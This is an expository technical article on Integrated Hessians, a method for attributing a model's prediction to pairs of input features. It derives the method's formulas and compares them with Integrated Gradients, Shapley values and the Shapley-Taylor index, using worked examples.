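# Integrated Hessians and gradient-based attribution to pairs of input features

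## Background: attributions, baselines and second derivatives

Integrated Hessians is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring pairs of its inputs. It extends feature attribution, which splits a prediction into one number per input. These numbers show which inputs mattered, but not whether two inputs acted separately or only in combination. When a sentiment model rates the phrase "not bad" as praise, the rating depends on the two words together, which separate scores for "not" and "bad" cannot show. Integrated Hessians computes this interaction from the model's second derivatives, though some related methods do so without them.

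### Features, baselines and attributions

We treat the model as a function f that takes d numbers, called features, and returns one number. A feature might be a pixel's brightness or one coordinate of the vector that represents a word. Many networks return several outputs, such as one score per class, so the analyst picks one to explain. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of the chosen class, which is the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities.

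Explaining a prediction requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to how people assign blame, by imagining what would have happened without the cause. A model usually needs a value for every feature, so a reference input, called the baseline x', has to represent the absence of features. The difference between feature i and its baseline value is Δ_i = x_i − x'_i. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline.

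An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to f(x) relative to the baseline. For linear models, the largely uncontroversial choice is to multiply each feature's coefficient by Δ, the feature's change from the baseline. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, discuss a model that predicts a day's bicycle rentals from weather data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model computes 100 + 10 × temperature − 4 × wind speed. The baseline is a day with temperature 15 and wind speed 10, and the day to explain has temperature 20 and wind speed 5. The prediction rises from 210 to 280. The attributions are 10 × 5 = 50 for temperature and (−4) × (−5) = 20 for wind speed, which add up to the rise of 70.

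A curved model has no fixed coefficients. The nearest substitute is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of f, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one feature moves and the others stay put. For

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂

the gradient is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁), which equals (5, 3) at the input (1, 1). The Hessian is the matrix of all second partial derivatives, and for this function it is the same everywhere:

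| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 2 | 3 |
| **x₂** | 3 | 0 |

The off-diagonal 3 means that raising x₂ by one unit increases the slope in x₁ by 3. The diagonal 2 means that the slope in x₁ also changes with x₁ itself, which is curvature in a single feature.

### Integrated Gradients

An obvious attribution for a curved model is the gradient at the input times Δ. For the function above, with baseline (0, 0), this gives the two features 5 and 3 at (1, 1), a total of 8, although the output rose only from 0 to 4. The method fails worse when the model saturates, meaning its output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its output climbs from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At the input x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and the model's only feature gets no credit for the change it caused.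 Trained classifiers often saturate on inputs they classify confidently.

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, therefore averages the gradient over the whole straight line from baseline to input:

φ_i(x) = Δ_i × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + αΔ)/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and Δ is the vector of all the Δ_i. In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by Δ = 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change. For x₁² + 3x₁x₂, the point on the line is (α, α), where the gradient is (5α, 3α), so the attributions are 5/2 and 3/2, which add up to 4.

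That agreement is no accident. IG satisfies completeness: its attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x'). The proof needs only the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x' + αΔ). Then

g'(α) = Σ_i Δ_i ∂f(x' + αΔ)/∂x_i, and so

f(x) − f(x') = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = Σ_i φ_i(x).

The argument requires a gradient along the line, though isolated kinks are harmless. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the function has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, and this holds along the entire line.

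Completeness holds for any smooth path from baseline to input, not only the straight line, but the attributions can differ a great deal between paths. For f = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ an attribution of 0, because the product stays at zero until x₂ moves. It gives x₂ the whole 1, even though the function is symmetric in the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always avoids this kind of asymmetry. Later work produced counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces them with four sets of axioms, each of which only IG satisfies within some class of attribution methods.

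### The Shapley value

Another way to repair the lopsided path is to average over feature orders, as the Shapley value from cooperative game theory does. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes this value using a random process that puts the features in a random order, switches them one at a time from absent to present, and credits each with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 1 when it comes last and 0 when it comes first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

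The Shapley value uses the model's output only at points where each feature equals either its baseline or its input value. In 1974 Aumann and Shapley developed a continuous counterpart for sharing costs, in which all participants' demands increase together from zero. IG applies that method to machine learning.

IG and the Shapley value agree on many simple functions, but not all. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x₁ is always the smaller, so IG assigns it the whole change of 1 and assigns x₂ nothing. The Shapley value assigns each feature 1/2, because changing either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective", which seems right. There is the same room for choice in how to divide a joint effect.

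### Interaction as non-additivity

Friedman and Popescu (2008) give the standard definition of a feature interaction in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. A function f has an interaction between two features if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Without an interaction, f is the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on the first feature and one that does not depend on the second. With only two features, this means f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂).

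If the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, an entry of the Hessian, is zero everywhere, the slope in x₁ never depends on x₂. Integrating that slope then gives f as a sum of two terms, one that doesn't depend on x₂ and one that doesn't depend on x₁. No such sum exists if the mixed derivative is nonzero anywhere. Friedman and Popescu square the mixed derivative and average the result over the data, which tests for an interaction anywhere in the model. To explain one prediction, *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) drops both the average and the square, so its score applies to a single input and keeps its sign.

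A version without calculus is useful for functions of on-off features. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the quantity

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which compares the effect of switching on x₁ when x₂ is present with the effect when x₂ is absent. If the two features do not interact, it is zero.

Now compare two functions at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0):

| | x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
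| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| IG attributions | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | 0 |
| Output after resetting x₂ to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

For the product x₁x₂, IG averages the gradient (α, α) over the line and attributes 1/2 to each feature. For the mean, the gradient is (1/2, 1/2) throughout, so the attributions are the same, as are the Shapley values. But in the product, either feature contributes nothing without the other, while in the mean each contributes its half regardless. Someone who had only the attributions would expect both outputs to fall by half when x₂ returns to its baseline, but the product falls to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that IG does not address interactions.

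Attributions can also be zero when features interact, because their effects cancel. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020), the paper that introduced Integrated Hessians, uses a network that represents exclusive-or: the output is high when exactly one of two features is on, and low otherwise. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ has the same pattern at the four corners. With the all-zero baseline, IG gives attributions of (0, 0) when both features are off, because nothing has changed, and also when both are on, because each feature's positive effect cancels its share of the negative joint effect. The interaction is visible in the polynomial's mixed derivative, which is −2. In a saturated network, however, a Hessian taken only at the input can miss the interaction. The paper's network is flat at every data point, so all its second derivatives are zero there, just as the gradient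 was in the one-feature example.

The same paper compares how two language models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network, trained from scratch, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians gave the pair "not" and "bad" a positive score in the transformer. In the convolutional network, most pairs had negative scores, including "movie" and "bad". This fits the idea that only the transformer had learned negation, though this is only one example.

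### What interaction is not

Butler and colleagues stress that interaction describes how a model combines features, not whether those features are correlated in the data. A model that adds the effects of temperature and wind speed has no interaction between them, even if the two are strongly correlated across days. Uncorrelated features can also interact strongly, as when a model multiplies the results of two independent coin flips.

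The two are still connected through training. Friedman and Popescu warn that when features are highly correlated, even a very accurate model can contain interactions that are absent from the process it imitates. Suppose the true relationship is x₁² and x₂ nearly equals x₁ throughout the training data. Then x₁x₂ fits about as well as x₁², so the data don't determine which one the model learns. The mixed derivative is 1 for x₁x₂ and 0 for x₁². Even a pairwise score that describes the model perfectly can therefore be misleading about the process the model imitates. Sarpong and Commey make the related point that most attribution methods do not measure the effect of an outside intervention on a feature unless one adds assumptions about how the data arose.

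Interaction also depends on the scale of the output. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review from statistics, notes that a nonlinear transformation of the outcome can sometimes remove an interaction. For positive features, the logarithm turns x₁x₂ into log x₁ + log x₂, which is additive. In classifiers, a transformation can create an interaction. A logit of x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, but the probability computed from it does, because the function that converts logits to probabilities is nonlinear. The interactions present therefore depend partly on which output is being explained.

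Interactions can also involve more than two features. In the function x₁x₂x₃, for example, three features have a joint effect. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) observes that a three-way interaction can exist only if every pair within it also interacts. A method that scores only single features and pairs, and whose scores must add up to the change in output, has to divide the three-way effect among those scores.

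### Chronology

IG appeared in March 2017. In September 2018, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues published Deep Feature Interaction Maps in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. The method changes one feature of a DNA sequence and records how the attributions of the other features change. In February 2019, Dhamdhere and colleagues first posted the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs of features or to larger groups up to a chosen size.

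Integrated Hessians followed in February 2020, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the full version by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee in 2021. An IG attribution is itself a function of the input, so the method applies IG again to measure how much each feature contributed to that attribution. Such methods have difficulty with ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. SmoothHess, from November 2023, addresses this by smoothing the network's output with a Gaussian.

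In August 2024, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues used integrated first derivatives of two encoders to score pairs that span two inputs, a word in a caption and a region in an image (*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*). In October 2025, Butler and colleagues extended Integrated Hessians to three or more features.

In *H-Sets* (April 2026), Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues use the Hessian only to find groups of interacting pixels. They score the groups by other means because saturation can make second derivatives understate an interaction's strength. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (May 2026), Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli explain an explanation, as Integrated Hessians does, but replace the second round of IG with a Shapley value so that the first round can be any attribution method. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision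 Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026) uses the two-encoder scores to study which parts of a picture people look at as they hear a sentence.

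## Deriving Integrated Hessians and what its terms add up to

Janizek and colleagues define the Integrated Hessians score for features i and j by applying IG a second time, with the attribution φ_i in place of the model:

Γ_ij(x) = φ_j(φ_i)(x)

This is the part of feature i's attribution that IG assigns to feature j. In the bicycle example, with temperature as i and wind speed as j, it measures how much of temperature's contribution to the forecast came from wind speed differing from its baseline. For the additive model used there, it is zero, because temperature adds 50 rentals at any wind speed.

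### The mixed term

Take two different features i and j. The definition of IG, with φ_i as the function to explain, gives

Γ_ij(x) = Δ_j ∫₀¹ ∂φ_i/∂x_j (x' + βΔ) dβ,

where β marks the position on the line from baseline to input. The next step is to differentiate φ_i with respect to x_j. Written out, φ_i(x) is

(x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα.

The factor in front does not contain x_j, so only the integral changes. Moving x_j by one unit moves the endpoint of the line by one unit, but it moves a point a fraction α of the way along by only α units. By the chain rule,

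∂φ_i/∂x_j (x) = Δ_i ∫₀¹ α ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αΔ) dα.

The outer integral needs this derivative at x' + βΔ, not at x. Two things change there. Feature i is now only βΔ_i from its baseline, so the factor in front picks up a β. The inner line is also shorter, since it runs from x' to x' + βΔ, and a fraction α of the shorter line is a fraction αβ of the whole. Substituting both gives

Γ_ij(x) = Δ_i Δ_j ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αβΔ) dα dβ.

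The appendix of the journal version has minus signs in the intermediate step where there should be plus signs, but its final formula is correct. Although applying IG twice gives a formula with two integrals, every second derivative in it is evaluated on the original straight line.

### The self term

When j = i, the factor (x_i − x'_i) also depends on the variable of differentiation, and the product rule adds a second piece:

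∂φ_i/∂x_i (x) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + αΔ) dα + Δ_i ∫₀¹ α ∂²f/∂x_i² (x' + αΔ) dα

Evaluating this at x' + βΔ and integrating as before gives

Γ_ii(x) = Δ_i ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + αβΔ) dα dβ + Δ_i² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i² (x' + αβΔ) dα dβ.

The second part of the self term has the same form as the mixed term. The first part contains only a gradient, so a linear model can have nonzero self terms even though its Hessian is zero everywhere. For f = 3x₁ with baseline 0 and input 1, the first part is 3 and the second is 0, so Γ₁₁ equals the IG attribution. The name "Integrated Hessians" is therefore slightly misleading, since the diagonal entries of the matrix also include first derivatives.

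### When derivative and integral can change places

Both derivations move a derivative inside an integral. The Leibniz rule permits this if ∂f/∂x_i and ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j are continuous over the region and the limits of integration do not depend on x. The limits are always 0 and 1, so only the continuity condition needs checking. Janizek and colleagues note that the sigmoid, SoftPlus and GELU activation functions have continuous first and second derivatives, and so do networks composed of them. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024) observe in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* that IG only differentiates a function, evaluates it along a line, integrates and rescales. These operations preserve infinite differentiability, so the attribution φ_i is infinitely differentiable if f is.

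ReLU does not meet the condition, so the formula can miss an interaction. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, and resetting either feature to 0 returns the output to 0, so the features interact. But the second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kink, where they do not exist, and the formula for the mixed term gives 0.

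The definition itself still works. Where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the attribution to the first feature is

φ₁(x) = x₁ × (1 − 1/(x₁ + x₂)),

which does depend on x₂. Applying IG to this function gives Γ₁₂ = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. All of the interaction sits at the kink, and the double integral misses it. The self terms from the formula are wrong too, at about 0.15 each, so the four entries add up to 0.31 when the output rose by 1. With smooth functions, the definition and the formula always agree.

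### One integral instead of two

The variables α and β enter the mixed term only through their product. If α and β are independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, the double integral is the average value of

u × ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + uΔ), where u = αβ.

To compute that average, one needs to know how often each value of u occurs. The product is at most u whenever α is at most u, which has probability u. For a larger α it is at most u when β is at most u/α. Adding the two cases gives

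P(αβ ≤ u) = u + ∫ᵤ¹ (u/α) dα = u − u ln u,

and differentiating gives the density −ln u. Dettmann and Georgiou (2009), in *Product of n independent uniform random variables*, derive the density for any number of factors, and theirs reduces to −ln u for two. The mixed term becomes

Γ_ij(x) = Δ_i Δ_j ∫₀¹ u(−ln u) ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + uΔ) du.

The same substitution in the self term gives

Γ_ii(x) = Δ_i ∫₀¹ (−ln u) ∂f/∂x_i (x' + uΔ) du + Δ_i² ∫₀¹ u(−ln u) ∂²f/∂x_i² (x' + uΔ) du.

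The weight u(−ln u) is zero at both the baseline and the input, and it peaks where its derivative, −ln u − 1, is zero. This happens at u = 1/e, a little over a third of the way along the path. About 60% of the weight falls on the half of the path nearer the baseline, and about 2% on the last tenth. The total weight is 1/4, so when the mixed derivative is a constant c, Γ_ij = cΔ_iΔ_j/4.

It may seem odd that curvature at the input, the point to be explained, counts for nothing. Taylor's theorem with its exact remainder supplies the reason:

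f(x) − f(x') = Σ_i Δ_i ∂f/∂x_i (x') + Σ_i Σ_j Δ_i Δ_j ∫₀¹ (1 − u) ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + uΔ) du

A second derivative describes a change in slope, which affects the output only over the remaining distance to the input. No distance remains at the input itself, so the weight 1 − u is zero there. The two weights are nearly equal close to the input and differ more towards the baseline. The self terms make up this difference, so they include part of the joint effects, which some critics count against the method.

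The input Hessian uses only the second derivative at u = 1, which is the only point on the path, other than the baseline, where Integrated Hessians gives zero weight. The two methods can therefore give very different scores for the same pair even when both are computed correctly. If two features begin to interact only just before the path reaches the input, their input Hessian entry may be large and their integrated score close to zero.

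### Rows, columns and the total

Each row of the matrix adds up to an IG attribution. The proof applies the completeness of IG to the function φ_i instead of f:

Σ_j Γ_ij(x) = φ_i(x) − φ_i(x')

The last term is zero, because φ_i contains the factor x_i − x'_i, which vanishes at the baseline. So row i sums to φ_i(x). Adding up the rows and using completeness once more, this time for f, gives

Σ_i Σ_j Γ_ij(x) = Σ_i φ_i(x) = f(x) − f(x').

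The single-integral form allows a direct check. Write g(u) for ∂f/∂x_i (x' + uΔ). By the chain rule, g'(u) is the sum over j of Δ_j times the second derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j at the same point. The whole of row i, self term included, is then

Δ_i ∫₀¹ (−ln u) [g(u) + u g'(u)] du.

The bracket is the derivative of u g(u). Integration by parts moves that derivative onto the logarithm. The boundary terms vanish because −u ln u is zero at both ends, leaving Δ_i ∫₀¹ g(u) du, which is φ_i(x). This argument needs the extra first-order part of the self term. Integrating only the Hessian would give rows that add up to something other than φ_i(x), and for a linear model they would add up to zero.

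The function from the background section, f = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), has these scores:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 7/4 | 3/4 | 5/2 |
| **x₂** | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |

The row sums are the IG attributions found there, and the four entries add up to the output change of 4. In numerical work, the same sums are a check on the approximation.

Rearranging the row sum gives Janizek and colleagues' reading of the diagonal:

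Γ_ii(x) = φ_i(x) − Σ_{j≠i} Γ_ij(x)

"Explaining Explanations" calls the self term Γ_ii the main effect of feature i after subtracting its interactions with every other feature. If all the mixed terms in a row are zero, the self term equals the feature's whole attribution, a property called self-completeness. The subtraction is arithmetically correct, but Γ_ii is not necessarily what feature i would have contributed alone.

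### A product and an exclusive-or

For f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), both steps are short enough to do by hand. The first application of IG gives φ₁(x) = x₁x₂/2. The gradient of this function is (x₂/2, x₁/2), which at the point (β, β) equals (β/2, β/2). Integrating over β gives 1/4 for each feature, and the second row is the same by symmetry:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
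| **x₁** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **x₂** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Half of the output change lies on the diagonal, although neither feature has any effect while the other is at zero. The quarters also appear when attribution doesn't use gradients. Baniecki and colleagues use the Shapley value for both rounds, on a function with a main effect x₁ and a joint effect I. Each of the four entries receives I/4 because each round splits the joint effect in half.

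The gradient method does not divide the value evenly when the features enter the function unequally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the rule for any product of powers of features with a zero baseline. If feature i has exponent m_i and the exponents add up to M, then Γ_ij is m_i m_j / M² times the function's value. For x₁x₂ this again gives quarters. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the self terms are 4/9 and 1/9 and each mixed term is 2/9, whereas the repeated Shapley value would still give quarters. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report one score per pair, Γ_ij + Γ_ji, which is twice the matrix entry.

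Derivatives and integrals act term by term, so the matrix for a sum of functions is the sum of their matrices. For the exclusive-or polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the terms x₁ and x₂ each put 1 on the diagonal, and −2x₁x₂ subtracts 1/2 from every entry:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| **x₂** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The row sums are zero, which matches the attributions IG gives when both features are off. But the matrices for the two inputs differ, because at (0, 0) all four entries are zero.

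In the trained exclusive-or network of Janizek and colleagues, the self terms at (1, 1) are +5.48 and the mixed terms are −5.48. This matches the polynomial's pattern, but most of the match follows from the algebra, so it is only limited evidence that the method works. Both IG attributions are zero, so the terms in each row must cancel, and since Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁, the whole matrix depends on one number. The network determines only that number's sign and size, and the sign is correct.

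Cancellation can also happen inside a single mixed term. For f = x₁x₂ − (9/8)x₁²x₂ at the same input and baseline, the power rule gives Γ₁₂ = 1/4 − (9/8)(2/9) = 0, yet setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. The mixed derivative, 1 − (9/4)x₁, is positive for the first part of the path and negative for the rest, and its weighted average is zero. A mixed term of zero therefore doesn't prove that two features don't interact, although features that don't interact always have one.

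### The other axioms

Besides completeness, Janizek and colleagues prove that Integrated Hessians satisfies several properties they think any interaction score should have. Most of these come from Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms for single features.

Interaction sensitivity concerns an input that differs from the baseline in only two features, i and j. Then

Γ_ii + Γ_jj + 2Γ_ij = f(x) − f(x'),

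and every score involving another feature is zero. This follows from completeness, because Δ is zero for all the other features. The axiom rules out the input Hessian, which returns only zeros for a saturated network no matter how far the output moved on the way there. It also rules out credit for a pair when one of its members has not left its baseline. That protection depends on the baseline being a good stand-in for absence: a black pixel compared with a black baseline scores zero even if its blackness is what the classifier relies on.

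Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Integrated Hessians satisfies this requirement because it uses only derivatives of f. The method in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* violates it because it uses the weights of a network's first layer, and two networks can have very different first layers and still compute the same function. Contextual Decomposition, which propagates separate contributions through each layer, also violates it, because of how it divides the layers' bias terms.

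Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. For an ensemble that averages ten networks' outputs, an analyst can compute a matrix of scores for each network and average the ten matrices. ArchDetect, a method that compares model outputs on mixtures of input and baseline, violates this axiom because it squares the differences between those outputs. Squaring also removes the sign, so ArchDetect's scores cannot show whether a pair raised or lowered the output.

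The first of two symmetry axioms concerns interchangeable features, which can be swapped without changing the model's output. If features i and j are interchangeable and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then Γ_ki = Γ_kj for any third feature k. A method that switched features on in a fixed order would break this rule by favouring whichever came last. The paper states the axiom for every k, but it holds in general only when k is neither i nor j. In the paper's exclusive-or network, the two features are interchangeable, and the axiom with k = 1 would require Γ₁₁ = Γ₁₂, but these are 5.48 and −5.48. The proof requires φ_k to be symmetric in i and j, and φ_i is not, because it has x_i − x'_i as a factor.

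The second kind, interaction symmetry, states that Γ_ij = Γ_ji. It follows from the equality of mixed partial derivatives when these are continuous. Wind speed therefore contributes as much to temperature's attribution as temperature contributes to wind speed's. The scores can't show the direction of an interaction, so they don't indicate that "not" modifies "bad" in "not bad".

These axioms are not unique to Integrated Hessians, since the Shapley-Taylor index also satisfies all of them in the comparison by Janizek and colleagues. The index has no rule that ties its pair scores to single-feature attributions, as the row sums do for Integrated Hessians. However, it guarantees that the effect of a set of features never goes to a smaller set within it, which Integrated Hessians does not. Janizek and colleagues call the choice between these two properties subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn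 prove that, for functions that equal their Taylor series, Integrated Hessians is the only linear method that divides products of powers by the m_i m_j / M² rule and whose scores for successive Taylor approximations converge to its score for the function. This result is a reason to choose Integrated Hessians only if one already accepts that rule.

### Attribution as an operator

Butler and colleagues describe the same construction in a way that makes several of these proofs almost automatic. An operator takes a function and returns another function, as differentiation does. Let A_i be the operator that turns a model f into its attribution function, so that A_i f = φ_i. Second-order attributions are then compositions,

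a_ij(x) = A_i A_j f(x),

and these coincide with the Γ_ij of Integrated Hessians. Linearity needs no separate proof, because composing two linear operators gives another linear operator. Like partial derivatives, the operators can be applied in either order.

Completeness also takes a compact form. The sum of all the operators turns f into f − f(x'), so it leaves unchanged any function that is zero at the baseline. Every attribution function is zero there. Hence

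A_i f(x) = Σ_j A_i A_j f(x),

which Butler and colleagues call marginalization, after the way summing a table of joint probabilities recovers the probabilities of one variable. For an additive model f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the mixed scores vanish, and applying A_i twice gives the same result as applying it once, f_i(x_i) − f_i(x'_i).

A third application yields scores a_ijk = A_i A_j A_k f for triples, and summing over k recovers a_ij. Repeating the earlier derivation for three different features gives

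a_ijk(x) = Δ_i Δ_j Δ_k ∫₀¹ ½ u²(ln u)² ∂³f/∂x_i∂x_j∂x_k (x' + uΔ) du,

where ½(ln u)² is Dettmann and Georgiou's density for a product of three uniform variables. This weight is half the square of the previous one, so it also peaks at u = 1/e and vanishes at both ends. The idea is older than the operator notation. Janizek and colleagues had remarked that one could apply IG k times, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defined the scores for every order in 2023, together with their values for products of powers.

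Third-order scores can separate models that the pairwise matrix cannot. Compare two functions of three features at (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline:

f = 3x₁x₂x₃

g = (4/3)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/3)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Both functions rise from 0 to 3, and all nine entries of each matrix are 1/3. For f, the power rule gives each entry 3 × 1/9. For g, a mixed term is (4/3)/4, and a self term is twice the mixed term, minus 1/3. Yet f consists entirely of a three-way effect, while g has none, and the score a₁₂₃ is 1/9 for f and 0 for g. A block of equal pairwise scores can therefore come from either kind of model, and there is no way to tell which from the matrix alone.

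Butler and colleagues test the theory on data generated from a known function of eight features,

f(x) = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈,

with each feature drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a little noise added to the output. They fitted a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty with a probability distribution over functions and is often smooth enough for these derivatives to exist. The fit used 500 samples, and the integrals used 100 points. The researchers computed second-order scores in two ways, from the Hessian formulas and by composing the attribution operators. They then obtained the IG attributions by summing each set of scores and compared them with attributions computed directly. All three versions approximately agreed. The second-order scores showed the interactions present in the true function, and the third-order scores showed the expected three-way structure.

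The three versions must agree in theory, so their agreement is mainly a check on the code and the numerical integration. Recovering the known structure is more informative, because the scores describe the fitted model, which first has to learn the interactions from the data. However, the conditions were favourable, with independent features, low noise and a simple polynomial. Butler and colleagues present the results in a figure without an error measure, so the test gives little indication of how small an interaction the procedure could find.

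Gaussian processes have the advantage that each attribution comes with a variance. The 2024 work on them shows that IG attributions of a Gaussian process also follow a Gaussian process, because A_i is linear. The same reasoning extends to A_iA_j when the model is smooth enough, so an analyst could put error bars on a pair score and check whether the data support the interaction or leave its sign uncertain.

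In a second experiment, Butler and colleagues explained predicted house prices in Taipei, using 416 observations and six features. They drew the second-order scores as a graph with features as nodes and wider edges between pairs with stronger scores. For three randomly chosen houses, the IG attributions differed but the graphs looked alike. Distance to the nearest metro station, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly in all three. The model passed a quadratic function of the features through a nonlinear logit link, so some of that joint action may come from the link rather than from anything particular to location.

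## Choosing how a joint effect is divided: Integrated Hessians or Shapley-Taylor

For x₁x₂, Integrated Hessians puts half of the output change in the self terms (see the previous section), while the Shapley-Taylor index puts all of it in the pair score. Both sets of scores add up to the same total, so we cannot use completeness to decide which division is better. That requires a definition of a joint effect that does not come from either method.

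### Pure joint effects

A pure joint effect of a set of features is a function that varies with exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who call it a synergy function, show that every model is a sum of such functions in exactly one way, with at most one function for each set of features. The construction needs no derivatives, only the model's output at mixtures of input and baseline. Let x_T be the input with every feature outside the set T reset to its baseline value, and let |S| be the number of features in S. The pure joint effect of S at x is

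J_S(x) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} f(x_T).

This alternating sum is the Möbius transform, a tool from combinatorics. For a single feature, it is the change in output when that feature alone moves from its baseline to its input value. For a pair, it is

J_ij(x) = f(x_{i,j}) − f(x_{i}) − f(x_{j}) + f(x'),

which is the four-point difference for on-off features from the background section, with all other features at their baselines. Larger sets work the same way. Each J_S is what remains of f(x_S) after one subtracts the baseline output and the pure joint effects of all smaller sets within S.

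For f = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ alone contributes x₁², x₂ alone contributes nothing, and their joint effect is 3x₁x₂. At (1, 1), x₁ alone therefore contributes 1 and the joint effect is 3. The self terms found earlier, 7/4 for x₁ and 3/4 for x₂, each include an amount of 3/4 from the joint effect, so together they contain half of it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that J_S is the only method of scoring all sets of features that meets four conditions. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), which is called completeness. A set scores zero if it contains a feature that the model ignores. If a set scores zero for some function, adding that function to the model leaves the set's score unchanged. A set also scores zero if the output stays constant when only its members move away from the baseline. The proof starts with single features and works up to larger sets. To score a set S, one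 can hold every feature outside S at the baseline. Once the scores of the smaller sets within S are known, completeness leaves only one possible score for S.

What counts as a joint effect depends on the baseline. With baseline (1, 0), the product x₁x₂ splits into x₂ + (x₁ − 1)x₂, so x₂ now has an effect of its own.

A model with 20 features has more than a million sets of features, too many to read. A method that scores only single features and pairs has to assign the joint effects of three or more features to those scores, and methods differ in how they do this. Integrated Hessians also divides the joint effects of pairs, although it could have left them undivided.

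### How Integrated Hessians divides a product

When the baseline is zero, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's rule from the previous section divides the value of a product of powers according to its exponents. If feature i has exponent m_i and the exponents sum to |m|, each single feature i gets m_i²/|m|² of the value, and each pair of features i and j gets 2m_im_j/|m|², counting both orders of the pair.

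The pair scores below include both orders, Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁, whereas Janizek and colleagues report a single matrix entry. For x₁x₂, their Γ₁₂ is 1/4 and the Shapley-Taylor score is 1. A factor of two in this fourfold difference comes from the methods, and the other comes from counting one order instead of both. Counting both orders doubles every pair score and leaves the self terms unchanged, so it affects how a pair compares with a self term but not how pairs rank against each other.

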